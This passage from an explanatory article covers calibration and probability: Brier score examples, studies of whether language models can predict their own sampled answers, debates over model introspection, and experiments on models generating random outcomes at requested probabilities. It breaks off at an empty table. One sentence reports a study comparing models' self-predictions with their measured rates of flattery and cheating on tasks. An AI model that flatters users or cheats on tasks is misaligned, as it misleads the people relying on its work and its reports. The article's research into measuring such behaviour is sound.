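The figures are also inconsistent within each quarter. In Murphy's formula, the Brier score minus the calibration term plus the resolution term should equal the variance of the outcomes, which can't exceed 0.25. For the highest quarter in the first study, the result is 0.214 − 0.008 + 0.070 = 0.276. This is probably because the researchers pooled everyone's forecasts to calculate the two terms for each bin, then gave each forecast its bin's values. If so, people who use the ends of the scale more often automatically get a higher resolution term. The Brier scores don't have this problem, and they show no reliable benefit or harm overall.

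Bolder forecasts can help or hurt, depending on how often the forecaster is right. Suppose two people raise their confidence in their answers from 65% to 80%. This brings confidence closer to accuracy for the well-informed person, who is right 85% of the time, but moves it further from accuracy for the other, who is right 60% of the time.

| How often the forecaster is right | Brier score at 65% confidence | Brier score at 80% confidence |
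| --- | --- | --- |
| 85% | 0.168 | 0.130 |
| 60% | 0.243 | 0.280 |

The well-informed forecaster was underconfident at 65%, so the change brings her closer to the truth. The other was already slightly overconfident, so the change makes him more so. Tannenbaum and colleagues found this pattern in all three studies, where higher knowability ratings generally went with better Brier scores on easy questions and worse ones on hard questions. They suggest, but didn't test, reminding people of the role of chance where overconfidence is common and of what they could know where underconfidence is common.

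The effect of perceived knowability on k also seemed to be larger among people who felt they knew more about the subject. That makes sense, because someone who feels completely ignorant will say something close to 50% however knowable the event seems. Tannenbaum and colleagues call this result tentative because it relies on a single question about how knowledgeable people felt.

Walters, Ülkümen and colleagues, in *Investor Behavior Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty*, apply the same distinction to the stock market. In an early summary of that work, Ülkümen and colleagues report that investors who see the market as more knowable diversify less, trade more often and value financial advice more. The three researchers behind the extremity experiments all took part, so this isn't an independent replication of their work.

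### Comparing calibration on facts and on chance events

Knowable and random questions usually differ in difficulty too, and people tend to be more overconfident on hard questions of any kind. In their accuracy analysis, Tannenbaum and colleagues dealt with this by comparing different people's answers to the same question. They also left out the third study. An arbitrary day has no single outcome, so they would have had to score those forecasts against the share of days on which one city was warmer. These shares vary much less than the 0s and 1s for yearly averages, so a difference in accuracy between the two tasks could have come from the questions. These precautions work for comparisons between people, but not for comparing a quiz score with a score on sports forecasts.

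Suppose a forecaster gets 65% right on both a geography quiz and a set of soccer matches. His average confidence is 80% on the quiz and 68% on the matches, so he is overconfident by 15 points on the quiz and 3 on the matches. The smaller error doesn't show that he understands soccer better than geography, since he picked the right answer equally often in both. The gap may come from his belief that geography is knowable and soccer is not. Seeing the weather as random may likewise contribute to the good calibration of weather forecasters, along with the feedback they get. Tannenbaum and colleagues cite a 1991 review in which Keren noted that the studies finding good calibration had all used events that repeat in much the same form.

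Tests of knowable and random events can still differ when people are equally accurate on both. On a quiz of 100 two-option questions, someone who knows 30 answers and guesses the other 70 will get about 65 right. If she can tell which answers she knows, she should say 100% for those and 50% for the rest, which gives an expected Brier score of 0.175. If the favourite in each of 100 soccer matches has a 65% chance of winning, the best possible forecaster will also get about 65 right, but her expected Brier score is 0.2275. She should say 65% for every match, so the matches test her calibration only at that probability, while the quiz tests it at 50% and 100%.

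A fairer comparison would therefore report accuracy and average confidence for each kind of question, and compare calibration only where the forecasts overlap. The tester should also use the same wording throughout, because asking "how sure are you?" about facts and "what is the chance?" about matches may lead people to use different evidence.

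## Can a forecaster predict its own random behaviour?

Language models can predict their own random behaviour to some extent, though researchers disagree about whether they do it better than another model could. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and software then draws one at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Predicting these answers is a good calibration test because the tester can measure the true chance of each one by running the prompt hundreds of times, each in a new conversation so that no run affects the next.

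Nobody can reset a person in this way. If a tester keeps asking someone whether he would rather visit Lisbon or Vienna, he will remember his earlier answers and may repeat them to be consistent, or switch because he is bored. Only his first answer is free of this problem, which leaves the tester with a single outcome. People's predictions about how they would behave in hypothetical situations are also systematically biased, according to *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026).

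Self-prediction also avoids two problems with factual quizzes. The model is unlikely to have memorised the answers, because its developers collected most of its training data before it had answered anything. The right answer is whatever frequency the tester measures, so there is no answer key to dispute.

### Measuring the gap

A simple protocol has four steps.

1. Run each prompt 200 times, in a new context each time, and record how often the model gives each answer.
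2. In a separate context, show the model the prompt and ask for the probability that it would give each answer.
3. Square the gap between the stated probability and the measured frequency.
4. Subtract the sampling noise, then average over many prompts.

Suppose the model picks Lisbon in 140 of 200 runs, a frequency of 0.70, but states a probability of 0.50. The squared gap is 0.2² = 0.04. Part of a gap can come from luck, because 200 runs don't reveal the true chance exactly. If p is the true chance, q is the stated probability and p̂ is the frequency in n runs, the expected squared gap is

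$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat p-q)^2\big] = (p-q)^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}.$$

This is the formula for the expected Brier score with the outcome noise divided by n. In the example, the noise is about 0.7 × 0.3/200 = 0.001. Subtracting it leaves 0.039, so the model's prediction is off by about 20 percentage points.

The correction matters more when predictions are good or runs are few. If a model is only 3 points off, its squared error is 0.0009, which is slightly less than the noise from 200 runs, so the tester needs many prompts to measure it. With 10 runs per prompt, the noise is 0.021, about half of the squared gap in the example. (Because the tester knows only the measured frequency, she should use p̂ in place of p and divide by n − 1. This gives the same result as the product used for two doctors' verdicts, averaged over every pair of runs.)

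The stated probability can also vary from run to run. Suppose the true chance is 50%, and the model gives 40% half the time and 60% the other half. Its average answer is right, but a user who asks once will get a number that is off by 10 percentage points. A tester can ask several times and report both the error of the average and the typical error of a single answer.

She should also check how well a constant prediction would do. A model might predict 50% whenever there are two options, which would look like self-knowledge on prompts where its choices are nearly even. The test is more informative if the measured frequencies vary widely across prompts.

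### Controls

A model might predict its own answers accurately without any special information about itself, for example by using the general pattern that chatbots tend to recommend Lisbon. To check this, the tester can have a second model predict the first model's answers. If the second model does equally well, general information is enough to explain the result. The comparison is fairer if the two models are equally capable, because a stronger model might make better predictions of any kind.

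The tester also has to decide whether the model may reason before predicting. A model that reasons can simulate answering the prompt and base its prediction on the result. This is a legitimate way to forecast, but the tester has to exclude reasoning to test what the model can report immediately. Reasoning can also change the behaviour being predicted, so the tester should state in the prediction prompt whether the model reasoned in the 200 runs.

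The sampling temperature also changes the answer distribution. If the model chooses between two one-word answers in a single draw, temperature T raises the odds to the power 1/T. A model that picks Lisbon 70% of the time at temperature 1 would pick it at the following rates at other temperatures.

| Sampling temperature | Probability of Lisbon |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 84% |
| 1 | 70% |
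| 2 | 60% |

The correct prediction depends on the temperature, so the tester should give the model the temperature she used. She can then change it, give the model the new value, and check whether the prediction changes by the right amount. If she leaves the temperature out, some of the prediction error may be due only to that missing information.

Stating a prediction can also alter the behaviour. If a model writes "I would pick Lisbon 90% of the time" and then has to choose in the same conversation, it may pick Lisbon to be consistent. It might also try to match the stated percentage, although *Failure to Mix* (2025) found that models are poor at answering with set probabilities. Asking for the prediction and the choice in separate contexts prevents both problems. This doesn't help if researchers train the model to predict itself, because training changes the model, so they have to measure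 its behaviour again afterwards.

### Predicting the share of correct answers

In an early experiment, Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict how often they would be right. They drew 30 answers to each trivia question at temperature 1 and used the share of correct ones as the target. If 20 answers were correct, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". The estimate came from an extra output they added to the model. They also tried having the model state a percentage, but saw no major gains in early experiments and didn't pursue it.

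On new trivia questions, the largest model's estimates were very well calibrated. They also responded to useful information that the model hadn't seen in training. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the estimate rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included an article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame.

Calibration was often poor on other kinds of task. When the model had trained only on trivia, it gave low estimates to nearly every question that asked for a missing word in a story, and its Brier score on these questions was 0.431. Adding story, arithmetic and programming questions to the training lowered the score to 0.108. The model trained only on trivia had apparently learned a good deal about which trivia questions it could answer, but less about its abilities in general.

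The estimates might also reflect how hard a question is for any model. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models that had the same design but different training text, using trivia questions that only one of the two answered correctly.

| | Questions only A got right | Questions only B got right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A's average estimate | 46% | 41% |
| B's average estimate | 41% | 48% |

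Each model gave higher estimates to the questions it could answer itself, but only by 5 to 7 points. The researchers then trained each model on the other's record. B predicted its own success better than A predicted B's, with a Brier score of 0.144 compared with 0.158. The two models predicted A's success almost equally well, with scores of 0.149 and 0.150. So the estimates contained some information specific to the model, but much of what they captured was the general difficulty of the questions.

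A model's share of correct answers can also be a misleading measure of its knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example of asking a model for a composite number between 1 and 100. About three-quarters of the numbers in that range are composite, so a model that picks a number at random will be right about 75% of the time, even if it doesn't know what "composite" means.

### Describing the whole answer distribution

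A model may also be able to describe all the answers it might give. An ideal description would be something like "probably Paris, but possibly Marseille or Toulouse", with each option weighted by how often the model gives that answer. *Self-reflective Uncertainties* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2025) tested this ability in 20 models, four of them trained for reasoning.

The SelfReflect measure compares such a description with 50 answers the model actually gave. A second model tries to predict a hidden word in a new answer, once using the description and once using the 50 answers. If the description is faithful, the two sets of predictions will have similar probabilities. A lower score means a smaller difference. In 94% of comparisons in a validation test, a complete description scored better than one that left out some possibilities and details.

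The table shows scores, multiplied by 1,000, for four of the models on factual questions. The first column is a baseline in which the model gives one ordinary answer, choosing the most likely word at each step. In the last column, the model samples 20 answers and then summarises them.

| Model | One ordinary answer | Asked for all possibilities | Reasoned about possibilities first | Summarised 20 answers |
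| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 96 |
| Phi-4 | 92 | 92 | 93 | 84 |

Asking these models to describe their possible answers was no better than ignoring the uncertainty, and reasoning made the descriptions slightly worse. The four reasoning models did no better. When it reasoned, Qwen2.5 72B tended to describe uncertainty it didn't have. On 36% of questions, it described several options even though its sampled answers all agreed. A single ordinary answer had the opposite problem and left out real variation on 46% of questions.

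The models did well when they summarised sampled answers, and on one set of questions they scored slightly higher than people who summarised the same kind of samples. So they could describe a distribution after seeing draws from it. This doesn't require self-knowledge, because an outsider could learn the distribution in the same way. The models tested were open ones from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

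### Reporting the temperature

A model that could detect its sampling temperature would know something important about its own answer distribution. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked an early Gemini model whether its temperature was high or low. When asked directly, it usually denied having a temperature. They then had it write a sentence about elephants before judging. It wrote a plain fact about their size at a low temperature and answered "low", while at a high temperature it wrote about "relentless hordes" and "quivering scents" and answered "high".

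Comșa and Shanahan count this as a minimal form of introspection because the temperature affects the sentence, which affects the report. They offer it as an illustration and don't measure how often such reports are right. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) measured this and found the reports no more accurate than guessing. A model also judged its own temperature no better than other models judged it. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), the problem is that a model asked for a "factual" sentence generally reports a low temperature whatever the setting.

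Both sides accept that a model can infer its temperature from text it has written, but they disagree about whether this counts as introspection. For self-prediction, that question matters less than when the model can make the estimate. If it has to write a sentence first, it is learning about its behaviour by observing it, as an outsider would.

### Predicting a conclusion without reasoning

One task in the benchmark Introspect-Bench looks much closer to the protocol above. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) gave models 196 ethical dilemmas, each with two options. They kept only dilemmas on which three other models disagreed strongly. Each model had to predict, without reasoning, what it would conclude after reasoning step by step.

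The researchers compared this prediction with the model's reasoned answer and with its "gut" answer, given without reasoning or any mention of prediction. For GPT-5.2, the predictions were much closer to the reasoned answers than the gut answers were. The researchers take this as definitive evidence that the model has access to its longer-term behaviour.

But the prompts ask the model to reason and then state a probability for each option, and the researchers average these probabilities over 10 runs. This doesn't measure how often the model would choose each option. A model that states 70% for option A every time might choose A in all 10 runs if it had to pick one. The task therefore tests whether a model can predict its own later opinion, which is useful but isn't calibration on chance. If the runs had recorded choices instead, 10 would have been too few for a precise comparison, because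 a measured 70% would have a standard error of about 14 percentage points.

The predictions may also have improved for the simpler reason that telling a model it is about to reason carefully makes it consider the dilemma more carefully straight away. The paper's analysis of Qwen3-32B fits this explanation, because the prediction prompt made the model spread its attention more widely over the text. Naphade and colleagues suggest that this leads to a broader analysis of the dilemma. A useful control would be to ask for another careful reasoner's conclusion and see whether the answer improves by the same amount.

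In another of the benchmark's tasks, models predicted a particular word of their own response at temperature 0, where there is almost no randomness. Accuracy ranged from 38% to 60% among the models in the main comparison. Across the benchmark's tasks, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). That comparison averaged over other models, some of which may have been poor stand-ins for the model they were predicting.

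### Does a model know itself better than others do?

In the best-known positive result, Binder and colleagues trained models to predict features of their own responses, such as the second character. A model trained on its own behaviour predicted it better than a different model trained on that same behaviour. They concluded that models have *privileged access*, meaning information about themselves that outsiders can't access.

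Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that this comparison doesn't account for how similar the models are. Two models with similar training give similar answers, so each can predict the other fairly well from its own preferences. Since every model is most similar to itself, it should predict itself best even without privileged access.

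"Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language" tested 21 open models with between 1.5 billion and 405 billion parameters. One experiment measured the probabilities a model gave to two possible next words, then asked the model which word was the better continuation. It compared the model's replies with its own probabilities and with those of every other model. Replies matched the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones. After allowing for similarity, a model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than they matched another model's. An experiment on grammar gave the same result, and there the correlation between a model's replies and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25.

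This is good evidence against privileged access in those tasks, but it has limits as a test of self-prediction. Song and colleagues asked which word was better, not which word the model would produce, and a model could reasonably answer the two questions differently. Their closest comparisons were between models that differed only in their random starting point, and they had such models only at 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Unlike Binder and colleagues, they did not train the models to predict their own behaviour.

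*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that a model predicts itself well because it can work out an answer from its own learned concepts, without having to observe its own processing. This reading is consistent with both results. The paper also mentions a test by Laine and colleagues in which two decision rules fitted a scenario equally well. All the models they tested were only slightly better than chance at predicting which rule they would use.

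Other experiments have produced some positive results. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) tested whether models could deliberately avoid the answer they would normally give, which requires some knowledge of that answer. On difficult science questions, four models succeeded in ways that random picking and the paper's other alternative explanations couldn't account for. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which two models reported how heavily they weighed different features when making choices. The reported weights correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights that explained the models' choices. Training on accurate reports raised the correlations to about 0.75, including on subjects that weren't in the training.

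The negative results include some very simple failures. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) had a DeepSeek model edit the description of a house so that its own prediction about the price would change. Only 21% of the edits worked, and telling the model to predict its own response to each edit raised this to 23%. In an example from *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, an edit to a prompt changed the models' answer from 623 to 622, but two models had predicted it would make no difference.

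*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compares models' predictions with measured rates of behaviour, such as flattery and cheating on tasks. The table shows the average correlation between predicted and measured rates across several kinds of behaviour.

| Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
| --- | --- |
| The model, asked a general question about itself | 0.04 |
| A generic question, not about the model itself | 0.16 |
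| The model, given its own past record | 0.19 |
| The model, shown the exact test items | 0.24 |
| An analyst, given the model's past record | 0.28 |
| Average behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

The average behaviour of other models was by far the best predictor, even though it used no information from the model being predicted. Models also made worse use of their own records than an analyst did. A lack of information about themselves is therefore unlikely to fully explain their poor predictions.

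The dispute over privileged access is only partly relevant to calibration tests, because a user who wants reliable self-predictions needs them to be accurate, whatever their source. Suppose two nearly identical models both pick Lisbon about 70% of the time, and each predicts 70% for itself and for the other. Neither model predicts itself better than the other model predicts it, but both are well calibrated about their own behaviour.

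### What a good self-prediction would show

Once the tester fixes the prompt and settings, the probability that a model will output "Lisbon" is also fixed, so uncertainty about that probability is epistemic. For a one-word answer, someone with access to the model's internal probabilities could read it off without generating any answers. Only the result of a given run is left to chance, and someone who knew the random numbers the software uses could predict even that.

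Self-prediction thus tests factual knowledge, where the facts are probabilities. In the protocol above, subtracting the sampling noise removes the effect of chance from the score and leaves the model's error about itself. The result is little evidence of whether the model could judge the chance of rain, because the model might have learned the right number, as a forecaster might remember that a six comes up one time in six.

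Naphade and colleagues show how such learning could happen. They trained Qwen3-8B to respond to 500 questions with randomly assigned words. They then asked it what its first or second word would be, a kind of question it hadn't been trained on. Its predictions shifted towards the words it had learned to give. The simplest explanation is that the model associated each question with a word and produced that word both when answering the question and when predicting its answer.

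A model's failure to predict its own behaviour is also hard to interpret. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* points out that standard training never rewards a model for predicting what it would do in a separate context. A model could handle probabilities well and still lack this information, just as it could lack the number of people in a census who earn more than $50,000. A tester can reduce the problem by showing the model 20 of its earlier answers. If 14 of them were "Lisbon" and the model had no other information, a sensible forecast would give "Lisbon" about a 68% chance on the next run, and a forecast of 50% would make poor use of the evidence.

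Unlike ordinary forecasts, self-prediction also lets a tester check second-order predictions case by case. She could ask the model to give a range, with 90% confidence, for its true chance of saying "Lisbon". Over 100 prompts, about 90 of the measured frequencies should fall inside the stated ranges, with a small allowance for sampling noise. The same check on X-ray scans would need many doctors for every scan.

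### Why consistent answers can be wrong

A model can predict its own answers perfectly and still be wrong about the world. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia 200 times and outputs "Sydney" every time. If it predicted a 100% probability of answering "Sydney", its self-prediction error is zero. But if it also gives a 100% probability to Sydney being the capital, it gets the worst possible Brier score, because the capital is Canberra.

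The spread of a model's answers can therefore be misleading even on questions with one right answer. A narrow spread shows only that the model is consistent, and it may be consistently wrong. The spread also depends on the temperature. At temperature 0, repeated answers to the same question are practically identical, although the model contains no more information than it did at temperature 1.

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, try to catch consistent mistakes by comparing several models. They call the spread of one model's answers "aleatoric". This is reasonable if the question is what the model will say next, but the uncertainty about Australia's capital is epistemic. Their measure has two parts:

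$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{spread} &= 1 - \text{average similarity among the model's own answers},\\
\text{total} &= 1 - \text{average similarity to the other models' answers}.
\end{aligned}
$$

They treat the total minus the spread as epistemic uncertainty. In the Sydney example, if identical answers have a similarity of 1 and different answers have a similarity of 0, the model's spread is zero because it always answers "Sydney". If three of four other models always answer "Canberra" and the fourth always answers "Sydney", the total is 0.75, all of it epistemic.

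The researchers tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks. Among the 5% of answers with the narrowest spread, models disagreed significantly more on wrong answers than on right ones. Adding this disagreement to the spread also helped distinguish wrong answers from right ones for two larger models on short factual questions. For GPT-4o, a randomly chosen wrong answer had a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one 70% of the time, up from 59% with the spread alone. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the rate rose only from 53% to 58%.

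Disagreement between models, like the spread of one model's answers, can be high because a question has many good answers. For example, models can write quite different summaries of a text that are all acceptable. The method also misses mistakes that the models share, as an ensemble of networks does.

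## Can a person or a model produce outcomes at a stated probability?

People and language models are bad at producing outcomes at a stated probability without help. People improve with detailed feedback, and models improve when they are given an external source of randomness.

Suppose a tester asks a man to say "heads" with a probability of 30%. He may know that this means about 30 times in 100 trials and still say it 42 times. If he knows that he says "heads" too often, he might even predict that number correctly. Knowing what a probability means, predicting one's own frequencies and acting at a requested frequency are therefore separate abilities. The tests in this section measure whether a forecaster can control its behaviour, while the self-prediction protocol measures whether it can describe that behaviour.

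### Testing a requested frequency

The simplest test of a model is to ask for one toss with a 30% chance of heads, repeat the request in many fresh contexts, and count the heads. If r is the requested probability and p̂ is the frequency in n runs, the test statistic is

$$z = \frac{\hat p - r}{\sqrt{r(1-r)/n}}.$$

With 42 heads in 100 runs, z is 0.12/0.046 = 2.6. Luck alone would produce a gap this large only about 1% of the time. The runs are independent, so the tester only has to check the frequency.

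If the tester asks for a whole sequence in one context, she also has to check whether each toss depends on earlier ones. Suppose a forecaster produces 101 tosses, which make 100 pairs of neighbours:

| Previous toss | Heads next | Tails next | Share of heads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heads | 3 | 27 | 10% |
| Tails | 27 | 43 | 39% |

Heads came up exactly 30% of the time, as requested. But independent tosses would show about 30% heads in both rows, and these shares differ by 29 percentage points. Squaring the difference and multiplying by the number of pairs gives a test statistic of 100 × 0.286² = 8.2. Independent tosses would give a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so these tosses are very unlikely to be independent. Anyone who noticed the pattern could bet on tails after every head and win 90% of those bets.

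Comparing neighbouring tosses doesn't catch every pattern. In the repeating sequence heads, heads, tails, tails, all four kinds of pair are equally common, but each toss is the opposite of the one two places earlier. The tester has to compare tosses at several distances, and even then she can't prove that there is no pattern.

### People alternate too much

The evidence on people comes from sequences, because people remember their earlier tosses. *Generation of Random Sequences by Human Subjects* (Wagenaar, 1972) reviewed 15 experiments in which researchers asked people to produce a random series. Almost all found systematic departures from randomness, and most found that people alternate too often, which leaves too few long runs of the same result.

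For example, 100 tosses of a fair coin have about an 81% chance of including a run of at least six identical results. If someone making up the sequence switches between heads and tails 60% of the time instead of 50%, the chance drops to about 46%.

The one experiment that found people to be good randomizers had them stamp an X or an O on cards. Wagenaar suspected that bored participants had kept using the same stamp because it was easier, which would have cancelled their usual tendency to alternate. He also warned that the results of the 15 experiments were hard to combine, because the number of options ranged from 2 to 26 and no two experiments differed in only one respect.

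It is also unclear whether people alternate too often because they misunderstand randomness or because they can't produce it. One theory is that they try to balance the options within short stretches. Some studies have tested people's understanding by showing them several sequences and asking which are random. In two of these studies, people reportedly chose correctly, although one used sequences that were very obviously not random. In three others, including one of Wagenaar's, people couldn't pick out the random sequences and preferred ones with too many alternations. This suggests that a mistaken idea of randomness is at least part of the problem.

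### Feedback helps

Neuringer (1986), in *Can People Behave "Randomly"?*, argued that producing random sequences might be a skill that nobody had taught the participants. He asked seven college students to press two keys as randomly as possible, in trials of 100 presses. At first, none passed his tests for randomness. They then got feedback after each trial on up to five statistics, such as the number of alternations. A table showed them how their results compared with the spread from a computer's random number generator.

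All seven learned to match the generator on all five statistics after an average of less than six hours of training. Four high-school students later did the same with ten statistics and less advice from the experimenter.

The students had learned more than how to satisfy the feedback table, but their sequences weren't fully random. On eight new tests, two of the high-school students passed all eight and the other two passed six. When Neuringer joined each student's last 6,000 presses into one sequence, all four failed the tests for patterns at distances of four and five presses. The skill also faded without feedback. Only two of the seven college students still passed all five original tests, though the group failed an average of one test, compared with four before training.

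Unusually, the college students had started with too few alternations. Neuringer thought this might be because pressing one key repeatedly at high speed was easy. He asked only for even odds, so his results don't show that people can learn to produce heads 30% of the time.

### Coin flips by language models

In *Flipping Against All Odds*, Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025) ran the fresh-context test on four language models. They asked for a 0 or a 1 at every whole-number percentage from 0% to 100%, and made 100 separate requests for each. They did this with four wordings, which gave the probability of 1, the probability of 0, or both in either order.

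The table shows the average gap between requested probability and observed frequency, in percentage points. (The researchers report the sum over all 101 probabilities, which is divided by 101 here.)

| Model | Only 1 mentioned | Only 0 mentioned | Both, 1 first | Both, 0 first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25 | 25 | 12 | 16 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 18 | 30 | 16 | 19 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18 | 19 | 21 | 23 |
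| Qwen2.5 72B | 21 | 19 | 19 | 22 |

Chance alone would give a perfect sampler an average gap of about 3 points. The average gap would be about 25 points for a model that always tossed a fair coin or one that always gave the likelier result. So with some wordings, Llama and GPT-4.1 nano did no better than a sampler that made little or no use of the stated probability.

Mentioning both probabilities halved Llama's gap but slightly increased DeepSeek's, so no wording works best for every model. Xiao and colleagues cite an experiment that found a similar effect in people, whose answers when imagining a coin toss depended on whether the instructions mentioned only heads or only tails.

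Reasoning before answering didn't reliably help either. In one run, Llama had to answer 1 with a probability of 75%. It proposed tossing three imaginary coins and answering 0 only if all three landed heads, which would make the answer 1 in 87.5% of cases. It then made up the result "tails, heads, tails" and answered 1. In another run, it correctly split the range from 0 to 1 at 0.75, then chose a number from the larger part. Describing the procedure correctly didn't help, because the model still had to make up the random result.

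### Recognising a coin's bias

Models are much better at judging whether coin tosses fit a given bias than at generating tosses that do. Xiao and colleagues used a program to generate 100 tosses at each of 11 probabilities, then asked Llama whether each set could have come from a coin with a given bias. Llama was usually right, and it made most of its mistakes by rejecting the correct bias when the observed frequency differed slightly, by chance, from the true probability.

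The researchers then replaced the program's tosses with Llama's own. Llama now often failed to match a set of tosses to the probability they had requested, except at 0% and 100%. Its sets contained too many 1s, so they looked like tosses of coins with a higher chance of 1.

Xiao and colleagues also cite Gupta and colleagues (2025), who found that models shown enough tosses update their estimate of a coin's bias roughly as Bayes' rule requires. A model can therefore infer from data that a coin lands heads 30% of the time and still be unable to produce heads 30% of the time.

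### Verbalized rejection sampling

*Rejection sampling* is a standard way to turn draws from one distribution into draws from another by discarding some of them. Xiao and colleagues wrote the method as a prompt and called it verbalized rejection sampling. It works as follows when the goal is to get heads 30% of the time.

1. A program tosses a fair coin.
2. The prompt tells the model the result, that it came from a fair coin, and that the target is 30% heads.
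3. The model reasons and then accepts or rejects the toss.
4. The program keeps accepted tosses and replaces rejected ones with new tosses, until it has enough.

The model should accept every tail and 3/7 of the heads, or about 43%. Out of 1,000 tosses, it would keep 500 tails and about 214 heads, and 214/714 is 30%. In general, if P is the target distribution and Q is the distribution of the original tosses, the model should accept a result x with probability

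$$A(x) = \frac{P(x)}{M\,Q(x)},$$

where M is the largest value of P(x)/Q(x), so that no acceptance probability exceeds 1. In this example, M is 0.7/0.5 = 1.4.

The method reduced the average gap across the four wordings from about 20 points to 6 for Llama, 7 for DeepSeek and 5 for Qwen, but only from 21 to 11 for GPT-4.1 nano.

This is surprising because accepting heads 43% of the time is itself a biased coin toss, which the models are bad at. One reason it works is that tails need no randomness. The model should accept all of them, and in the experiments models were nearly always right when the correct decision was certain. Only the decisions about heads can go wrong, and those errors shrink on the way to the final result. If the model accepts heads with probability a and accepts every tail, the final share of heads is

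$$\frac{0.5a}{0.5 + 0.5a} = \frac{a}{1+a}.$$

Suppose the model accepts 63% of heads instead of 43%. The final share is 0.63/1.63 = 39%, so an error of 20 points becomes one of 9. For small errors and targets up to 50%, the final error is about (1 − r)² times the original one, where r is the target. The error therefore shrinks to about half at a target of 30% and to about a quarter just below 50%, but it barely shrinks near 0%.

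At a target of exactly 50%, the model should accept everything, so the method returns the program's tosses unchanged. Xiao and colleagues argue that using a program for the original tosses doesn't weaken their result, because the model still makes the probabilistic decision. That is fair for most targets, but the improvement is largest where the model has to add the least randomness, so it is weak evidence that models have become better at making random choices.

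The researchers also tested how much of the improvement came from the prompt alone. They kept the wording but removed the random tosses by always showing the model a 1, and they set the target so that the correct acceptance rate equalled the probability they wanted. Llama's average gap was 12 points, compared with 20 for direct requests and 6 for the full method. The wording therefore helped Llama, but the same change made GPT-4.1 nano worse.

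It isn't clear why the wording helped, but better arithmetic evidently wasn't the reason. Llama often left M out of its calculation, and when the researchers told it how to include M, its gap in the prompt-only test rose from 12 points to 18.

### Newer models

Models released since then have the same problem. *UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 448 sampling tasks, such as drawing a number from a named distribution, shuffling a short list or giving a possible output of a random program. It ran each task 100 times in separate calls and compared the results with 10,000 draws from the correct distribution.

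They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the share of results below each possible value in the two sets and finds the largest difference. A model failed a problem only if chance would produce a difference that large less than once in 10,000 tries. With 100 draws, this allows a difference of about 22 percentage points, so a model could match the requested probability for a coin very loosely and still pass.

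| Model | Problems passed with 2 draws | With 20 draws | With 100 draws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 95% | 77% | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 74% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98% | 63% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 34% | 5% |

A random number generator passed every problem. With reasoning turned off, the models usually gave plausible single answers, but their answers over many runs had the wrong distribution. Turning reasoning on raised the 100-draw scores of four open models by at most about 4 points on the text and code problems. Nemotron's score depended strongly on the sampling temperature. It was about 5% at 0.1 and 40% at 1.2.

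In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini models to choose one of four servers to inspect, each with equal probability, so that an attacker couldn't predict the choice. Over 1,024 separate calls, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose server C 70% of the time and server B 30%, and almost never chose A or D. An attacker who learned this could attack D and succeed 99.9% of the time, compared with 75% if the choices were truly random.

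Training after the initial text-prediction stage may be partly responsible. When Gu and colleagues asked for a random digit, the reasoning version of OLMo 3 7B gave the digit 3 a probability of 69%. The base version gave no digit more than 14%.

Sequences show the opposite pattern. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could see all its earlier digits, it used each digit about equally often but tended to avoid recent ones, much as people avoid repeating heads. When it wrote a long list in one go, it sometimes repeated the same pattern every ten digits. Judged by frequencies alone, both sequences would have looked much more random than they were.

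Models sample well when given a random number. Gu and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B the number 0.639 and asked for a random choice from seven colours. It multiplied the number by seven, rounded down and picked the corresponding colour. Qwen3 models with at least 8 billion parameters passed statistical tests for choosing digits this way and for drawing from a bell curve. Given a random number between 0 and 1, the model only has to calculate, whereas verbalized rejection sampling gives it only a fair toss, so it still has to supply some randomness.

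Letting a model run code is another solution, but it can fail. Gemini's code called an ordinary random number generator, but separate runs gave the same result, apparently because the software that ran the code started the generator from the same state every time. Telling the model to set the starting state from the clock largely fixed this, although Gemini 2.5 sometimes didn't follow the instruction.

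Some researchers want models to manage without such tools. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a series of arithmetic steps for this purpose, and argues that a model that has to call a random number generator "has merely memorized the vocabulary of probability". This seems too harsh, since a statistician can understand probability and still use a coin when she needs a fair toss.

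### Control and calibration

A requested-frequency test alone doesn't measure calibration, because the tester chooses the probability and the model forecasts nothing. Testing calibration as well requires adding a self-prediction test. Here are three invented models, each asked for 30% heads.

| Model | Predicted frequency | Actual frequency | Error in control | Error in self-prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
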